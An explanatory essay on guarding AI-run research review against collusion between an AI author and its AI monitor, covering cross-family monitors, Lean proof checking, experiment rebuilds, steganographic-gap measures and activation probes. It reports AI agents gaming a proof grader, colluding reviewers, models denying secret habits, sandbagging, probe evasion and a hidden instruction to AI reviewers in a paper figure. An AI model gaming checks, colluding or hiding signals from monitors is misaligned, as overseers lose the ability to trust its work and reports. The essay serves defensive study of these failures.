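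The same leakage can help the developer. Prasanna and colleagues took 14 Llama models that other researchers had trained to have a secret habit and deny it. They then trained ordinary copies of Llama, the students, on these models' answers to everyday questions. When asked directly, the secretive models revealed the habit 22 per cent of the time on average and the students 65 per cent, apparently because knowledge of the habit transferred more readily than the tendency to deny it. The student figure comes from the stage of each student's training at which it revealed the habit most often, but Prasanna and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on this choice. A developer could train a student in the same way on datasets that another model wrote, then question the student about that model.

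### A monitor from another family

The obvious precaution is to use a monitor built on a different base model from the one that wrote the output, and this works well against number sequences. Liu and colleagues had malicious teacher models from three families generate numbers, which they used to train students from all three. Data from the Qwen teacher led a Qwen student to give malicious answers 45.2 per cent of the time, but a Llama student only 0.43 per cent and a Gemma student 0.21 per cent. A preference for owls also transferred more weakly between families in every pairing.

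Ordinary language may pass traits between model families more easily than number sequences do. The animal preference that survived filtering in the tests by Prasanna and colleagues had passed from Qwen to Llama, mostly through chat answers. Vo and colleagues mention one possible reason: models from different families represent words more similarly than they represent number sequences. Prasanna and colleagues suggest another, that an animal preference is simple and may be little more than a word the model produces easily. The secret habits were more complex, and they passed much less well to a smaller Llama with a different base. Research reviews are written in ordinary language, so a developer can't assume that the very low rates for numbers apply to them.

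Brand names are also an unreliable way to tell whether two models belong to the same family, because different companies may build on the same openly released model. Later training does not undo the connection. In the experiment with secret habits, a student that shared only the earliest stage of training with its teacher confessed almost as often as one that shared all of it (63 per cent versus 65 per cent).

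Besides the confidentiality problem that OpenAI's transcripts raised, the main cost of the precaution is lost ability, which none of these experiments measures. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a loyal monitor from the author's family catches 80 per cent of deliberate flaws and a monitor from another family catches 60 per cent. If the related monitor has a probability $q$ of being compromised, and catches nothing when it is, the two are equally good when

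$$0.8(1-q)=0.6,\qquad q=25\text{ per cent}.$$

The 25 per cent threshold applies to $q$, the chance that the monitor is compromised *given that the author is sabotaging its work*. If the monitor is a copy of the author, or a model trained on the author's data, $q$ could easily exceed that threshold.

If the developer used both monitors and investigated every objection, it would catch 92 per cent of the flaws if the related monitor is loyal and the two monitors' mistakes are independent, and 60 per cent if the related monitor is compromised. The developer would have to run two reviews and deal with more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly objected to 10 per cent of sound work, the pair would object to about 19 per cent. The developer would also have to avoid fine-tuning the second monitor on the author's reviews, even if that improved its scores.

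## Checking proofs and repeating experiments instead of rewriting them

Even a monitor from another model family might be dishonest. For some research artifacts, the developer can rely much less on a monitor's judgement, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language and a second system can repeat an experiment. Both can supply part of the quality check that the code-rewriting task lacked.

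### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and every step of the argument in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, and a program checks each step against those rules.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first states that for all whole numbers $a$ and $b$, if $a=2m$ for some $m$ and $b=2n$ for some $n$, then $a+b=2k$ for some $k$. The author then supplies a value for $k$, here $m+n$, and a justification that $2m+2n=2(m+n)$. Lean translates this into one long expression built from elementary steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the expression proves the statement. If the author had offered $m+n+1$ as the value of $k$, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

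The rest of Lean, which searches for steps and fills gaps, is much larger than the kernel and may well contain bugs. These bugs matter less because the kernel checks the resulting proofs.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepts a valid proof with bizarre names and a roundabout method as readily as an elegant one. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so formal proofs have agreed equivalents, as digital signatures do. The developer doesn't have to find a replacement proof, because it can give the monitor only the statement and confirmation that the kernel accepted a proof. The monitor then never sees whether the author used induction or contradiction, a choice that could carry a signal through any number of small edits.

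Somebody still has to read the statement, because the kernel doesn't check whether it expresses what the mathematician meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement $a-b=0$ appears to mean that $a$ and $b$ are equal, but for natural numbers it is true whenever $a$ is no larger than $b$. The kernel would accept a correct proof of this weaker statement, and an honest author could easily write it by mistake.

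Reading a statement usually takes far less time than reading its proof. OpenAI says that one of its models has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. At ten minutes a page, reading it once would take 191 hours. With a formal proof, the committee could concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it. Those would be long for a theory this complicated, but probably much shorter than 1,147 pages.

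### Thirty-four false solutions in 27 minutes

A formal checking system failed in an experiment that Google DeepMind published on September 3, 2026. The researchers wanted to study how AI agents collaborate and had not planned to test for cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the set-up. One hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 conjectures already written in Lean. They could use a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library, where the system posted every proof that the automated grader accepted. They were told not to cheat and that any submission that bypassed verification would be rejected, but only the grader enforced this.

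Clark writes in *Import AI 472*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, that the conjectures ranged from simple problems to ones nobody had solved. The agents solved 37 of them correctly in 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it get credit for proving something trivial instead of the conjecture. Other agents looking for good techniques in the library found the false proofs and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

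According to the published accounts, Lean's kernel correctly checked proofs of trivial statements, and the grader recorded them as proofs of the conjectures. A second, independently written kernel would not have helped, because it would have accepted the same proofs. The developer has to keep the original statement where the proof's author can't change its meaning, and confirm after the check that the proof is of that statement.

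False statements would make good honeypots for testing a grader. If Lean's rules are consistent, a false statement has no proof, so a grader that accepts a proof of one must be broken. If even one of the last 34 problems had been false, the agents would have exposed the grader's flaw by "proving" it.

This works less well against an agent that cheats only occasionally. If 5 of the 71 problems were false and an agent cheated on three chosen at random, it would have a 20 per cent chance of cheating on at least one of the false ones. Cheating on ten would raise that to 54 per cent. A capable agent might also recognise a false statement and choose not to cheat on it.

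The pace was also a warning, because the agents went through the last 34 problems about twice as fast as the first 37, although the last group was presumably harder. Anyone watching the totals might have become suspicious or concluded that the agents had made a breakthrough.

### The agents that complained

All the agents ran on the same model, so the case also provides some evidence about whether copies of a model cover for each other.

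| Group | Share of the agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised objections |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs |

Twenty-four of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw objected to its use. By contrast, none of the agents that coordinated on the Hugging Face message board alerted a human.

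But the DeepMind agents had a reason to complain that a monitor would not have. A problem closed to everyone else once an agent had solved it, so each false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. One of the whistleblowers also guessed that the organisers were testing for alignment, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. A complaint also doesn't prove that an agent is loyal, since Clark names two converts that cheated and also reported the flaw to the organisers.

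The agents' reasons for switching are worrying for anyone who relies on instructions. One agent reasoned that the threat of rejection "now appears to be a bluff" because the grader kept accepting other agents' false proofs. Others switched after repeatedly losing problems to agents that had done much less work.

One agent, prover-rho, wrote a small test file that confirmed the flaw, declined to exploit it and filed a bug report. A developer could run the file without having to decide whether prover-rho was honest. An untrusted monitor's objection to a formal proof can thus be as easy to check as the proof itself, whereas relying on its approval requires trusting the monitor. It would make sense to ask such monitors mainly for faults that a computer can confirm.

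The complaints didn't stop the cheating. Nobody read the agents' feedback channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The researchers argue that repairing one grader after another can't keep up with the cheating. They propose monitored communication channels, rules that the agents help to make, and penalties that increase with repeated offences, The Indian Express reports. Some of these measures may be useful for large groups of agents, but they would give untrusted models more influence over what counts as a valid result. A laboratory with a few important proofs to check would do better to fix the statement, repair the grader and have a person read the complaints.

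### A release of 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent mathematics shows how much research still lacks formal proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all formalized in Lean. On October 6, its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger collection of results from an unreleased model.

That collection had 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing. The company warned that some results without formal proofs could contain errors.

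Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof and OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results appeared without full verification. The two figures may measure different things.

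OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi places the three among the results without Lean proofs. One would expect to find such an error there, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

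Three withdrawals in a day are a poor measure of the number of errors, because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors.

Many of the manuscripts were also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems, found the paper unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them.

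These reactions don't settle whether the proofs are right, because an expert might be equally baffled by nonsense and by a correct argument that a machine has explained badly. The Leiden Declaration, which an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, warns of the opposite problem, a proof that looks convincing but contains an almost invisible error, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

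An AI reviewer had similar difficulty. When the writer in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, Sol called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Sol may have found a real error or failed to follow a stronger model's reasoning. A Lean proof of the right statement would let a developer ignore Sol's opinion on whether the result is correct. Otherwise, the developer again has to choose between reviewers that are too weak and reviewers that might collude.

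Formal proofs may also be scarcest where they would be most useful. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven notable. Only one of these had a formal proof, whereas the overall rate of 42 per cent would predict about three. With so few papers, the difference could easily be chance, but it could also be because a formal proof needs formal definitions of everything it mentions, and in a new area somebody has to write those first.

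### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

A manuscript and its Lean proof can be different arguments. OpenAI released both a manuscript and a Lean proof for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the manuscript. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

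This is probably a fixable nuisance for mathematicians, but in a review for hidden signals it means the kernel's approval doesn't cover the paper's prose. The author still had all the usual free choices in writing the paper, and a monitor that reads it is exposed to all of them. The developer can treat the paper as an optional explanation and withhold it from the monitor until someone has approved the formal statement.

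Lean also can't verify how an author obtained a result. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Mathematicians want these mainly to judge how capable the model is, but they also matter for sabotage because a misaligned author could find a proof and claim to have failed, and the kernel would have nothing to check.

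Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If an author chooses its own problems, it can also freely choose the formal statement. Picking one of 1,024 equally suitable problems would encode a ten-bit mark, and the monitor has to see the statement to review it. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers set the problems, so honest agents could choose only which to attempt.

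### Rebuilding an experiment from a short description

No kernel can check an experiment, because the result depends on what happened when somebody ran it. The closest substitute is to have a second system rebuild the experiment without the author's code. A careful version would have four steps:

1. A person or a trusted model condenses the author's report into a short description of the question, the method, the data and the measurement.
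2. The developer removes the claimed result from the description.
3. A second system writes new code from the description and runs the experiment.
4. The developer's own software measures the outcome and compares it with the claim.

Removing the claimed result stops the second system from adjusting its work until the numbers match. The developer has to measure the result for the same reason that DeepMind needed a sound grader. If the second system reported its own score, the developer would have to trust that system as much as it would have to trust a monitor.

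A rebuild discards the author's variable names, comments, random seeds and order of steps, so no one has to work out which of them were arbitrary. It also discards figures, which a tool that paraphrases only text would leave unchanged. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomedical engineering paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in one of its figures, in print too small and too close in color to the background for most readers to notice. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it in a preprint, and the publisher has since retracted the paper. Unlike a collusion signal, the instruction was in plain English, so any model that could read the figure could understand it.

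The rebuild keeps the description and the claimed numbers, and both can carry information. The four settings in the invented methods paragraph could hold up to 19 bits in total. The developer can reduce this by giving the second system ranges instead of exact values, such as a step size between 0.0003 and 0.0005, and letting it choose. This also tests whether the author's exact value of 0.00037 mattered, which the developer had to guess when rewriting code. The value was unimportant if the result holds across the range, but part of the finding if the result appears only at 0.00037.

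Rebuilding can also expose a hidden flaw that rewriting might accidentally repair and so conceal from the monitor. A rebuilt program would probably lack the flaw too, but the developer would compare its result with the author's. In the earlier averaging example, a new script that added the numbers properly would output 1 instead of 0.84, and the developer would know that something was wrong. The laboratory could then keep the rebuilt program, whose results it has seen, and discard the original.

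Repeating an experiment from its description can miss flaws in the method itself. Suppose an author randomly splits a collection of photographs with many near-duplicates into training and test sets. Some test photographs will be almost identical to ones the network trained on, so the measured accuracy will be too high. A second system that follows the description will also split the photographs at random and get the same inflated accuracy. Finding the flaw requires examining the data or questioning the method, so the developer still needs a reviewer for the design.

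### What PaperBench measured

PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, tested whether AI agents could rebuild the research in 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. Each agent had to write all the code itself without looking at the original authors' code. A separate computer then ran the agent's program from scratch. The benchmark's developers worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and an AI judge decided which ones each submission met.

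The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21 per cent. Machine learning PhD students and graduates reached about 41 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of their attempts.

These percentages are the share of requirements that a submission met, weighted by importance. An agent could earn partial credit for suitable code that never reproduced the main result, so a score of 21 per cent does not mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers. The models tested are now well out of date, and current ones would very likely score much higher.

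The design is more useful to a developer today than the scores. Running every submission on a clean computer prevents an agent from presenting results that its code can't produce. The detailed requirements show where a rebuild went wrong, which a single pass-or-fail verdict would not. But the AI judge reads the agent's code, including names and comments, so a signal hidden there could reach the judge. A developer worried about collusion should give most weight to requirements that ordinary software can measure, such as whether the accuracy falls within a stated range.

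PaperBench also gave its agents entire papers. A short description leaves less room for signals but omits more of the details an agent might need to rebuild the work, so the task would probably be harder.

### When the rebuild fails

A successful rebuild is fairly good evidence for a claim, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. The claim could be false, the description could have left out something essential, the second system could have made a mistake, or the effect could be real but too small to show up reliably in one run.

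How strongly a failed rebuild suggests that a result is unsound depends on how often the second system can rebuild sound results. The following example uses invented rates, with 1 per cent of claimed results unsound and rebuilds appearing to confirm 5 per cent of unsound results.

| Sound results that the system can rebuild | Chance the claim is unsound after a failure | Chance the claim is unsound after a success |
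|---|---|---|
| 90% (familiar method) | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 30% (new method) | 1.4% | 0.17% |

If an experiment uses a familiar method, a failed attempt to repeat it makes the claim almost nine times as likely to be unsound as before. If the method is new, a failure barely changes the odds, because most attempts to repeat sound results also fail. A success is informative either way, unless the flaw is in the described method, because repeating the experiment would usually reproduce that flaw.

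Trying several times helps a little. If the attempts were independent, a sound result from a new method would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five. But an unsound result would also have a 23 per cent chance, so the developer should count all the attempts and not stop at the first success. The attempts would probably not be independent, because a system that misunderstood the description once would be likely to misunderstand it the same way again.

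The developer could ask the author what went wrong, as human researchers do. An honest author might explain that the method needs a longer warm-up period or a particular version of the data. But each answer brings back some of the author's free choices, and after enough questions the description could be nearly as detailed as the original code. The author could also use its answers to send information to the second system, so a person should decide which details to pass on.

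Alternatively, the developer can combine the two programs. Suppose the original works, the rebuild does not, and both have the same 16 parts. The developer replaces eight parts of the rebuild with the author's versions and runs it again. If the result appears, the important difference is among those eight; otherwise, it is among the other eight. Repeating this halving finds the part responsible in four runs, provided that only one is responsible and the result is clear each time. Noisy results would require several runs per step, and each run could take as long as the original experiment.

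A person then has one part to examine instead of a whole program. That part might contain an error that produced the effect, an undocumented setting that the method needs, or something added deliberately. The developer knows that it affects the result, so no one should alter it to remove a possible signal before understanding why it matters.

Rebuilds are least effective at catching false reports of failure. A misaligned author might try a promising method half-heartedly and report that it doesn't work. If the second system follows the same description, it will probably fail too, which will seem to confirm the report. To catch this, somebody would have to put real effort into making the method work, and a laboratory can do that for only a few of the methods its models report as failures.

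## Detecting a hidden signal by its effect on the reader

A developer who can't reword an artifact and lacks the resources to rebuild the experiment behind it can study the artifact's readers instead. If the artifact contains a hidden signal, a reader who knows the code can do something with it that a comparable reader without the code can't. The difference might show up in the reader models' answers or internal workings.

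### Why comparing with honest text is circular

Anwar and colleagues argue that comparing a language model's reasoning with honest examples is circular. To collect the examples, the developer would first have to tell honest reasoning from dishonest reasoning, which is what the detector is meant to do.

Even a perfect collection of honest examples would not expose a sender whose messages follow exactly the honest distribution. But prisoners hide messages for a purpose, so a warden who finds nothing in the letters might still notice that the prisoner who received them now knows when the guards change shift.

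### What a reader gains from a message

Usable information is how much seeing a message improves a reader's success at a task. It depends on the reader as well as the message. An encrypted letter contains everything the original did, but it is useless to someone without the key.

To measure it, the developer asks a reader a set of questions with known answers, once without the message and once with it. If $U$ is the reader's score, the gain is

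$$I = U(\text{question and message}) - U(\text{question alone}).$$

The steganographic gap is the suspected reader's gain minus the gain of a trusted reader who has similar abilities but does not know the code. Suppose the suspected reader gets 60 of 100 questions right without the message and 90 with it, while the trusted reader goes from 55 to 65. The gap is

$$(90-60)-(65-55)=20\text{ points}.$$

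Comparing only the final scores would give 25 points, but the suspected reader was already 5 points better before it saw the message.

Anwar and colleagues usually divide the gap by the suspected reader's gain, which here gives 20/30, or 0.67. So two thirds of the suspected reader's gain from the message was unavailable to the trusted reader. A value of 1 would mean the trusted reader gained nothing.

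The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on its length. A ten-bit mark that determines the monitor's verdict could therefore produce a large gap, while pages of irrelevant hidden text would produce none.

### A gap of 0.92 on coin flips

In the clearest experiment, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips and work out which side was up at the end. Anwar and colleagues trained one version to reason normally, one to use a few private words in its reasoning, and one to use a larger private vocabulary. They then gave each version's reasoning to a reader that might or might not know its words.

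| Suspected reader | Comparison reader | Suspected reader's gain | Comparison reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger vocabulary | No private words | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Larger vocabulary | Smaller vocabulary | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Smaller vocabulary | No private words | 50 points | about 15 points | 0.70 |
| No private words | No private words | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

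The comparison reader lacked the same number of private words in the two middle rows, yet the gaps were very different. The developer therefore has to measure how well a comparison reader performs and can't infer it from how many private words the reader lacks.

The gap can be negative when the comparison reader is too weak. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a simple cipher to scramble varying amounts of a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning before a second model read it. When the second model was equally strong, the gap rose smoothly from 0 with nothing scrambled to 1 with everything scrambled. With a 3-billion-parameter reader, the gap was negative when little was scrambled, because that reader was worse at the problems to begin with and readable reasoning helped it more than it helped the stronger model.

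A comparison reader can also be too closely related to the suspect. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, other readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5. They suggest that related models may partly decode each other's ciphers, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered. If the first explanation is right, a developer who chooses a trusted reader closely related to the suspect will underestimate what is hidden.

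The result also depends on the question asked. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the digits readable. The gap stayed near zero when they asked for the answer to the problem, because the digits were enough to find it. The gap rose sharply when they asked whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, since that could be learned only from the words.

A signal that everyone can read produces no gap between trained and untrained readers. In one experiment, a model learned to describe some loan applicants in a positive tone and others in a negative tone. The untrained reader picked up on the tone at least as well as the trained one, and both predicted about 88 per cent of the decisions correctly. Similarly, confident prose in a research paper could mislead an honest monitor, and comparing the two readers would not reveal the problem.

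### A paraphraser that translates

Giving the trusted reader longer to think reduced the gap on the coin-flip task, because the reader worked out the private words more often. Anwar and colleagues then trained a small model to decode the reasoning for the trusted reader by paraphrasing it. They rewarded the model when the gap was small and penalized it when the paraphrase changed the suspected reader's answer.

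The paraphraser trained with a reward for a small gap between the two readers' gains nearly eliminated that gap, while a second paraphraser, trained without the reward, did not. The first made the hidden content plain to the trusted reader, and the suspected reader gained about as much as before.

That is useful to someone who wants to read a model's reasoning, but putting the same paraphraser between an author and an untrusted monitor would be a mistake. Its training penalised it for changing what the suspected reader did, so a colluding monitor might still get its signal. For research review, the developer would instead want to reward the paraphraser for reducing the suspected reader's gain while preserving the trusted reader's. Anwar and colleagues did not test this. Such training would also need many examples with known answers, which are easy to generate for coin flips but scarce for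 new research.

### Trying the test on a monitor's verdict

For the test to work, the developer must be able to capture the message and replay it to each reader separately. Observing the readers' responses must be safe, and any hidden content must affect those responses soon enough for the test to detect it.

A monitor's verdict on research code seems to meet all three conditions. The developer can copy the program, show it to two models and ignore what they recommend. If the monitor runs the program, it can use an isolated computer. A request for leniency should affect the verdict immediately, although the test would miss a signal to overlook a different change next month.

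Scoring the verdicts is harder, because a stronger reader can do better without any hidden signal. Suppose the developer has 200 research programs, half of them known to be flawed, and asks each reader which ones are flawed. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. If an honest, strong monitor gets 85 per cent right and a weaker trusted model gets 60 per cent, their gains over guessing are 35 and 10 points. The 25-point gap arises only because the trusted model is less capable at analysing code.

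Collusion would make this gap smaller, because the monitor scores well on this question by finding flaws but would use the signal to decide which flaws to ignore. If it deliberately passed 20 flawed programs that it would otherwise have caught, its score would fall to 75 per cent and the gap to 15 points.

The developer therefore needs a question that the signal helps to answer. One option is to use 100 programs that the author deliberately sabotaged and 100 in which the developer planted flaws, and measure how well a reader's verdicts separate the two groups. The reader scores a point for approving a sabotaged program or rejecting one with a planted flaw.

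| Reader | Rejects of 100 sabotaged | Rejects of 100 planted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, strong monitor | 85 | 85 | 50% |
| Weaker trusted model | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Colluding monitor | 10 | 85 | 87.5% |

These numbers are all invented, but they show that differences in ability can cancel out. The honest readers score no better than guessing, while the colluding monitor stands out by 37.5 points.

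This works only if the two kinds of flaw are equally hard to find. If the sabotage were subtler and the honest monitor rejected only 60 of the sabotaged programs, it would score 62.5 per cent and look mildly suspicious. The developer would also need examples of real sabotage. It could train an author model to produce them, but that model might not use the same signal as one that became misaligned on its own.

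Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing the suspect with several trusted readers of different strengths. If the gap shrinks steadily as the trusted readers improve, a difference in understanding is the more likely explanation. If the gap persists with very capable readers, a hidden signal becomes more plausible. In research review, though, even the strongest trusted model is usually weaker than the monitor, so some of the gap would probably remain and the developer couldn't tell which explanation was right.

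Rare signals are also hard to detect, because the gap is an average over all artifacts. Suppose a mark appears on one artifact in 100 and raises the suspected reader's accuracy on that artifact from 50% to 100%. The average gap is only half a percentage point. If the two readers' errors were independent, the developer would need about 80,000 artifacts for that gap to equal two standard errors.

A suspected reader could also hide its advantage by deliberately doing badly. To look normal, it would have to do about as well as the trusted reader, which is difficult if it doesn't know who the trusted reader is. The developer could make this harder by scoring the suspected reader's everyday verdicts as a monitor, so that there is no separate test for it to recognise. But someone must then find out which verdicts were right, which might take months for new research.

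### Looking inside the agents

The alternative is to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A developer can train a simple classifier called a probe to recognise patterns in them. This requires access to the model and examples of the behaviour to look for, but not correct answers to research questions.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Oxford, applied this to groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They created a benchmark called NARCBench. In its main part, four agents sit on a committee and vote between two options. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. The researchers ran each scenario twice, once with four honest agents and once with two agents instructed to steer the vote secretly and given a private channel for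 planning.

The probe learns a direction $d$ that separates the colluders' activations from those of the honest agents. If $z$ is an agent's standardised activations, its suspicion score is

$$s=z\cdot d.$$

The simplest way to judge a group is by its highest score. Another way is to subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With scores of 2.4, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, that gives 2.15 − 0.20, or 1.95. Rose and colleagues tried five such methods, and none was best in every case.

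They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them, without further training, on six other kinds of task, including code review and a research pipeline. They also used a card game in which one agent secretly signalled to another through ordinary table talk. These are the AUROC figures for the highest-score method, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Committee | All six new tasks | Code review | Research pipeline | Card game |
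|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

GPT-OSS has results for only three of the six new tasks, because its other attempts at collusion ended in refusals or failed the researchers' checks. Its score of 0.12 on the research pipeline means that the probe usually rated the honest groups as more suspicious than the colluding ones.

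The card game result is the most encouraging because the game involved hidden signals. The best method for each model reached at least 0.99, while Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups. But the best method differed between models, and a developer would have to choose one without knowing which would work best.

The figures for code review and the research pipeline are based on very little data. Each task had only six scenarios, so each figure compares at most six colluding runs with six honest ones.

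AUROC also doesn't show how well a method works when false alarms must be rare, which matters a great deal when collusion is rare too. On Llama, with a limit of 1 per cent false alarms, the best method caught 38 per cent of collusion in the six new tasks. That limit is approximate, because with at most 36 honest runs, a single false alarm already gives a rate of almost 3 per cent.

### Two reviewers who were never told to collude

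Rose and colleagues had told their colluding agents to collude. They also tested a setup devised by Xinrui Shi and colleagues that is much closer to research review. Two agents judge each other's work, but a limit on message length prevents either from sending enough for the other to verify, so an honest reviewer should refuse to approve the work.

In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved anyway. The agents mentioned collusion in their explanations in only two of those 229 rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

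Rose and colleagues don't know whether these agents were colluding or just showing poor judgement. A careless reviewer might have no collusive intent for a probe to detect, so the result doesn't prove that probes miss real collusion. But it is a reason not to rely on the near-perfect scores from committees whose colluders had been told what to do.

### Detecting the instruction

A probe trained on such committees could succeed just by detecting the instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused. They ran 1,476 code reviews and 2,500 committee discussions using the NARCBench scenarios.

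The published training method could not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instruction and private messages from the text that the model processed, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On code review it fell to 0.75. The probe had therefore relied mostly on the instruction, or on the note telling the refusers that they had declined. Part of the drop might have come from giving the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

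The second problem they found is that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, when the outcome is already in the text. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices separated agents that colluded from those that refused in new scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.98. The best version of the probe for monitoring whole committees caught 45 per cent of collusion attempts at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It most often misjudged honest agents that had made private agreements, which are a normal part of teamwork.

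An untrusted monitor in a laboratory would have no instruction to collude, because the developer writes its prompt. Any aim it shared with the author would come from its training. Mohsin and Rahman's most relevant experiment is therefore the one in which they trained the goal into the model's weights. They fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies and others on honest agents' replies, and gave both groups the same innocent prompt. The instruction-based probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, even though it had not been trained on any fine-tuned agents.

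This is better evidence for using probes in research review than the original committee results, but the agents pursued the planted goal openly when they voted, and the probe may have detected some trace of the colluders' style that fine-tuning left behind. Mohsin and Rahman had set its alarm threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms, but the probe flagged 21 per cent of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies and 28 per cent of those with no fine-tuning. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the groups with the planted goal.

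Agents that know about the probe are harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents that something was reading their internal states, the share of attempts caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but nobody had trained these agents to evade a probe.

### Access to both models

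NARCBench's method needs the activations of every agent in the group, which in a research review means both the author and the monitor. A company that runs its own models can read their activations, as can anyone running openly released ones. A laboratory that rents another company's model as its monitor normally can't, so using this method would often mean giving up the protection of a monitor from a different model family.

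A review can also involve fewer agents than a committee. Several of the NARCBench methods compare the most suspicious agents with the others, but when an author colludes with its only monitor, no honest agent remains for comparison. The developer would have to compare the pair with other pairs doing similar work.

That comparison also determines the alarm threshold. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold to give 1 per cent false alarms on committees, but it gave 2.5 per cent on code review, and one set on code review gave 4 per cent on committees. They recommend resetting the threshold on honest examples of the new task, which requires no examples of collusion.

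For a new kind of research, though, the developer would have to know that those examples were honest. Suppose the developer used 300 of the untrusted monitor's own reviews, 15 of which were collusive and had the highest suspicion scores. A threshold set to flag 1 per cent of the reviews would flag three of those 15 and miss the other 12.
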